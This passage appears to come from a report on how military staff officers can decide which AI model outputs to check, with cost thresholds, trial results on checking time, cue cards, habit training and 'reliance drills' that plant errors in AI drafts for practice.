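To compare the two sides, she has to express the harm from an error in minutes. If a wrong fuel total would make six planners each redo four hours of work, the error wastes 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. Some errors, such as one that strands a convoy under fire, can't sensibly be measured in minutes, and she should check outputs that could contain them whenever she can.

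Take the earlier example of 200 outputs, and suppose each check takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of errors. Checking the 48 outputs that the cue flags takes 8 hours, and checking all 200 takes 33. Before the update, 25% of the flagged outputs and 5.3% of the others are wrong. The lowest cost of an error at which a check pays for itself is therefore

Flagged: 10 ÷ (0.25 × 0.9) ≈ 44 minutes

Unflagged: 10 ÷ (0.0526 × 0.9) ≈ 211 minutes

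If an uncaught error wastes less than 44 minutes, no output is worth checking, and if it wastes more than 211 minutes, every output is. The cue changes her decision only between those figures. The table adds the checking time to the time lost to uncaught errors.

| Cost of one uncaught error | Check nothing | Check flagged outputs | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 hours | 12.6 hours | 34.3 hours |
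| 100 minutes | 33.3 hours | 23.3 hours | 36.7 hours |
| 500 minutes | 166.7 hours | 84.7 hours | 50 hours |

The cue saves her the most time when an error loses her about 111 minutes. Without the cue, she would then do equally well by checking everything or nothing. Using it saves her 12 hours over the 200 outputs.

After the update, 5% of the outputs in both groups are wrong, so the cue no longer affects which outputs are worth checking. Any output is worth checking if the loss from an error exceeds 222 minutes.

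A small improvement in the model can also switch the best choice from checking every output to checking none. If each missed error wastes 215 minutes, every output is worth checking before the update, and about two errors get through. After the update, no output is worth checking, and all 10 errors get through. The total time spent on checking and lost to errors falls from 40.5 hours to 35.8, but the commander gets about five times as many errors from the better model. A commander who can't accept that should set a limit on errors instead of minimizing the total time.

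*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a mathematical model of people who hand work to AI. A slight change in the worker's or the AI system's ability can switch the worker's best choice between doing the task herself, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating it without checking.

That model also includes the time a worker needs to redo a task after finding an error. If correcting an output takes the officer 20 minutes, both of her pre-update thresholds rise by 20 minutes, to 64 and 231 minutes.

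Checking can also introduce errors, as when the officer "corrected" a total for the soldiers on loan that was already right. Suppose she spoils 2% of the right outputs she checks, and each spoiled output does as much harm as an uncaught error. Without counting correction time, the threshold rises only from 44 to 48 minutes for flagged outputs, but from 211 to 352 minutes for unflagged ones. Nearly 19 in 20 unflagged outputs are already right, so she has many more chances to spoil one than to fix one.

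### Who pays for the check

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* separates the worker's interests from the institution's. On a military staff, an officer loses ten minutes by checking the AI's output, but a mistake she doesn't catch can leave a convoy without fuel. If she considers only her own workload, she'll check too little. The commander can help by deciding in advance which kinds of output should be checked.

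Effort affects whether people correct an AI, even when the stakes stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

Making checks quicker may therefore do more good than another hour of class. If the tool opened each cited report at the right page and cut a check from ten minutes to three, an unflagged output from before the update would be worth checking when an error would lose at least 63 minutes, down from 211. The officer might also be more willing to check.

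She also needs some idea of how often the model is wrong. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) deals with a similar problem. An analyst can buy cheap AI scores or expensive human ones, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. If nobody knows how reliable the AI's scores are, the analyst first runs a pilot in which the AI and people score the same items.

A staff could also check the first 30 outputs after every update, which would take five hours. Even if all 30 were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. The officers would still need to log the results of later checks, including checks of some outputs that show no warning cue.

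### What the trials measured

The ten-minute check is an assumption. Trials give some idea of real checking times, but they mostly measure the total time people take to use AI advice, which includes more than checking.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 physicians up to five written cases about treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. This group took an average of 802 seconds per case, and the physicians with only the usual sources took 690. After adjustment for differences between physicians and between cases, the gap was about two minutes (95% confidence interval 17 to 221 seconds). The GPT-4 group also scored higher (43.0% compared with 35.7%).

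Goh and colleagues suggest that using the model may have given physicians a pause to think. But the trial doesn't show how much of the extra time they spent checking rather than typing questions or reading long answers. The scoring gave credit for good points without deducting for bad ones, so physicians' longer answers may explain some of the gain. About a fifth of the physicians had used a language model at most once before, and practised users might have been faster.

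Even so, some tasks may not leave staffs spare time for checks. When an AI agent writes a spot report in 90 seconds, the staff has plenty of time to check it. Assessing what the enemy might do next is more like the physicians' cases, and a staff that uses a model for it may finish later than it would have without one. The assessment would then have to be good enough to justify both the extra drafting time and the time spent checking it.

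Everett and colleagues timed something closer to an independent estimate. In their trial, clinicians who answered before seeing the model's opinion took 688 seconds per case, and those who saw it first took 631. That 57-second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Six people in the answer-first group hadn't followed the instructions, and without them the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant (p = 0.016). The second comparison is less reliable because it excludes people for what they did after the groups had formed.

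Both figures are far below ten minutes, probably because the clinicians had to think about the case anyway. An officer's quick estimate would miss more errors than opening the reports. If the estimate takes a minute and a half and catches a third of the errors, it is worth making for an unflagged output before the update when an error loses more than 86 minutes. A full check is worth making only when an error loses more than 211 minutes.

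### Advice against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants earned half a point for a valid but inferior choice. In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, with countdown timers in every other block.

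| Measure | No AI | AI's advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per puzzle, no timers | 63 | 48 | 65 |
| Seconds per puzzle, timers | 41 | 39 | 56 |
| Average score, no timers | 58% | 74% | 75% |
| Average score, timers | 59% | 72% | 75% |
| Followed wrong or inferior advice, no timers | – | 51% | 37% |
| Followed wrong or inferior advice, timers | – | 56% | 42% |

Answering first took 17 seconds longer with or without timers, and average scores were about the same. At these rates, someone working with timers would earn about 66 points an hour by seeing the advice first and 48 by answering first. That is a large loss if the aim is to get through many routine drafts.

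A second experiment assigned 316 people to work either with timers throughout or without them. Without timers, the two arrangements didn't differ significantly in speed, score or how often people followed bad advice. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster but followed more of the bad advice, and scores again didn't differ significantly. A staff might still choose the slower arrangement if following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

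Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't always take longer. Swaroop and colleagues note that the veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* took about the same time in either order.

Time pressure may also affect people after it ends. In the first experiment, people who had worked with timers stayed fast in the next block without them. If officers respond the same way, a week of urgent briefings could weaken their checking in the quieter week that follows. The experiment covered only minutes, though, so this is speculative.

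### A year of lessons for three models

Suppose an officer uses all three developers' models on the portal, each gets four updates a year, and she needs a new half-hour lesson after every update because none of the old cues still work. Her cue lessons take

3 models × 4 updates × 0.5 hours = 6 hours a year

Half an hour is a reasonable guess. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people about one model, and all of them finished the lesson and two rounds of 20 questions within an hour and a quarter. Some still predicted the model's failures badly, so a lesson that worked for everyone might take longer.

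For habits, suppose the officer takes an eight-hour course once and four one-hour refreshers every year, which is 12 hours in the first year and four in each later year. After four years, both programmes have taken 24 hours, and the habits programme has the lower total from then on.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the habit course took 20 hours, like the AI literacy course for physicians in Pakistan, it would take ten years for cue lessons to use as many total hours as habit training. If half of the updates left the cues intact, cue lessons would take three hours a year and would always require less total time than habit training. An officer who used only one model would need two hours of cue lessons a year.

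Someone also has to find the cues. Suppose testing a new version and writing the lesson take 50 hours, or 600 hours a year for 12 updates. A staff of 20 that did this work by itself would spend 30 hours per officer each year on preparation, five times as much as on the lessons.

A central office could spread that preparation time over many users. If all of the nearly 1.7 million users Kelley reported in July took the lessons, they would spend about ten million hours a year on them. Preparing separate cues for 100 kinds of staff work would take 60,000 hours, less than 1% of that. But a central office might be slow. If a model changes every 13 weeks and the new lesson takes three weeks to arrive, officers work with out-of-date cues nearly a quarter of the time.

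General checking habits take more of an officer's time after the course than during it. An officer who receives 200 outputs a quarter and checks them all spends 133 hours a year on checks. With the old model, checking only flagged outputs would take 32 hours. The difference between six and 12 hours of training is small by comparison, and a course that teaches her which outputs to check could easily save more time than it takes.

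For example, suppose an error would waste more than 222 minutes in 20 of her 200 outputs, about 100 minutes in another 80, and less than 44 minutes in the other 100. She could check all 20 in the first group and only the flagged ones in the second. If the cue flags 24% of each group, she would make 39 checks in six and a half hours, compared with 33 hours for checking everything. After the update, she would drop the cue and check only the 20 in the first group.

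### Habits as the base, with cues on a dated card

A course could combine the two by teaching habits in class and putting the cues on a reference card. The card would give the model's version, the test date and a date after which officers should ignore the card. For each cue, it would show the error rate and a similar case that the model gets right. Reading a new card might take five minutes, so 12 updates a year would take an hour instead of the six hours of lessons.

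Officers should use the card to decide what to check first. If the officer has 16 hours for checks, she can check 96 outputs. If she starts with the 48 flagged outputs and picks the other 48 at random, she catches about 13 of the old model's 20 errors, compared with fewer than nine if she picks all 96 at random.

Once the new model arrives, both methods catch about four of its 10 errors. An expired cue therefore does little harm in this example if she still has a habit of checking other outputs. If she checks only the outputs the card flags, she catches only about two of the 10.

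Some drivers saw the absence of a known limit as a "green light," which shows that some people will use a card this way. The card could make this less likely by stating how often unflagged outputs are wrong, because "One in 19 outputs without a warning is still wrong" is harder to misread than an empty space.

Officers who get a card instead of a lesson don't practise matching its cues to real drafts, and some participants misapplied advice about sociology even after a lesson. Limiting the card to a few cues would help, as would using it during refreshers.

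### Lessons on failures that models share

The staff could also teach officers about failures common to most language models, such as leaving out something the task requires or making more mistakes late in a long conversation. One yearly lesson would cover all three products, and officers wouldn't have to wait for someone to test each version.

These lessons are likely to flag more outputs for the same number of errors. Suppose a warning about long inputs flags 160 of the old model's 200 outputs and 18 of its 20 errors. About 11% of flagged outputs are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. The warning changes the officer's decision when the time lost to an error is between 99 and 222 minutes. If each error loses 111 minutes, the warning saves her 3.3 hours compared with having no cue, while the narrower cue saved 12 hours.

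But the narrow cue saves no time after the update. If the broad cue kept working for a year, it would save about 13 hours, slightly more than the narrow cue saved in the one quarter it worked. The better choice depends on how long each cue lasts, so a staff with little time to test models should probably start with the failures that models share.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists teaching AI literacy among the proposed ways to protect people's independent judgement, but says the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on the task, the users and the setting. A lesson on shared failures would be more useful to officers if its examples came from their own kind of work.

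The table compares the hours in each programme under the assumptions already given, with one hour a year for the lesson on shared failures.

| Programme | First year | Each later year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue lessons for three models | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Habit course and refreshers | 12 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Habit course, refreshers, shared failures and cards | 14 hours | 6 hours | 32 hours |

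The combined programme takes eight hours more than either of the others over four years. After the first year, it takes six hours a year, the same as cue lessons alone. At 111 minutes lost per error, a working cue like the one in the example would save more than eight hours in a single quarter.

### Refreshers with planted errors

The refreshers can cover both kinds of training if officers practise on drafts with planted errors. Some errors should match a cue on the current card, and others should be detectable only through a source check or an independent estimate.

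The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a version of this called "reliance drills", which organisations could use to monitor overreliance. In a drill, an organisation secretly adds mistakes to an AI system's output and watches whether users reject them. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) proposed the idea in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, comparing it to the fake scam emails that companies send their employees.

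Hunter and colleagues set out five steps for organisers, who choose a mistake that matters but isn't obvious, assess what could go wrong, run the drill, look for unintended harm and then help people who failed. They first give those people a simple warning, and add a course only if the problem continues. For military operators who use AI to spot threats, the drills would take place only in a training environment, because a false report during a real operation could kill people.

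The proposal suggests planting a mistake in perhaps one email in a thousand when doctors answer patients with AI help. At that rate, an officer with 800 outputs a year would have a 45% chance of seeing no planted error all year, which is too infrequent for practice. An instructor can safely include several an hour in a training exercise.

Individual results will be rough estimates. An officer who catches eight of ten planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Results from a class of 20 would be a much better guide to whether the course works than to whether one officer needs more training.

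A first exercise could help an instructor divide the hours. In both experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, people who followed more bad advice than others in the first half tended to do so in the second half too. Instead of giving 100 officers an hour each, a school could test everyone for half an hour and give another hour to the 50 who followed the most bad advice, for the same total of 100 hours. The experiments tested people in only one sitting, though, so the school should repeat the test rather than label anyone permanently.

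Drills can also make people too suspicious. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing users so that they don't start rejecting good advice, and warn that some may switch to unmonitored AI tools to avoid the drills. An exercise should include sound drafts as well as flawed ones, especially sound drafts with a surprising but correct figure. It should also count an unjustified rejection as a mistake, so that an officer can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

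Some exercises should leave out the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after some months of working with it. An officer who no longer estimates fuel herself may likewise lose the knowledge of units and quantities that makes her independent estimate useful.

Nobody knows yet how well the drills work. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students, in which one group would work without AI, another with it, and a third with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback. They report no results. The best reason to expect some benefit is that process-control trainees checked more after their aid had failed during practice.

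### When seconds count and no source is open

Error cues have the clearest advantage when the officer has almost no chance to check, as with the Patriot crew. Suppose she gets a model's summary of incoming reports during an attack. She can't open the reports and has 20 seconds to pass on a warning or hold it back, so she can only act on the summary or ignore it.

The rule for that choice needs no checking time. If *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, she should ignore it when

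harm from acting on a wrong output ÷ harm from ignoring a right one > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The right-hand side is 1 divided by the error ratio. With the old model, it is 3 for flagged outputs and 18 for the others. If acting on a wrong warning does ten times as much harm as ignoring a right one, she should ignore flagged warnings and act on the rest. She can make that choice in a moment if she has practised it.

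Swaroop and colleagues didn't teach anyone the AI's error patterns, so their experiments don't show whether people can use a cue under pressure. But people who saw the AI's advice first followed more of its bad advice when they had timers on the screen. An officer under time pressure might likewise forget a cue that she could recite in class, which is a reason to practise with a clock running.

The cue has to be current because she can't check the warnings. Suppose acting on a wrong warning is still ten times as harmful as ignoring a right one, and she keeps using the cue after the update. She would now ignore 40 warnings, 38 of them right, and do more harm than if she had acted on all 40. A unit with this kind of job should test a new version before its officers rely on it.
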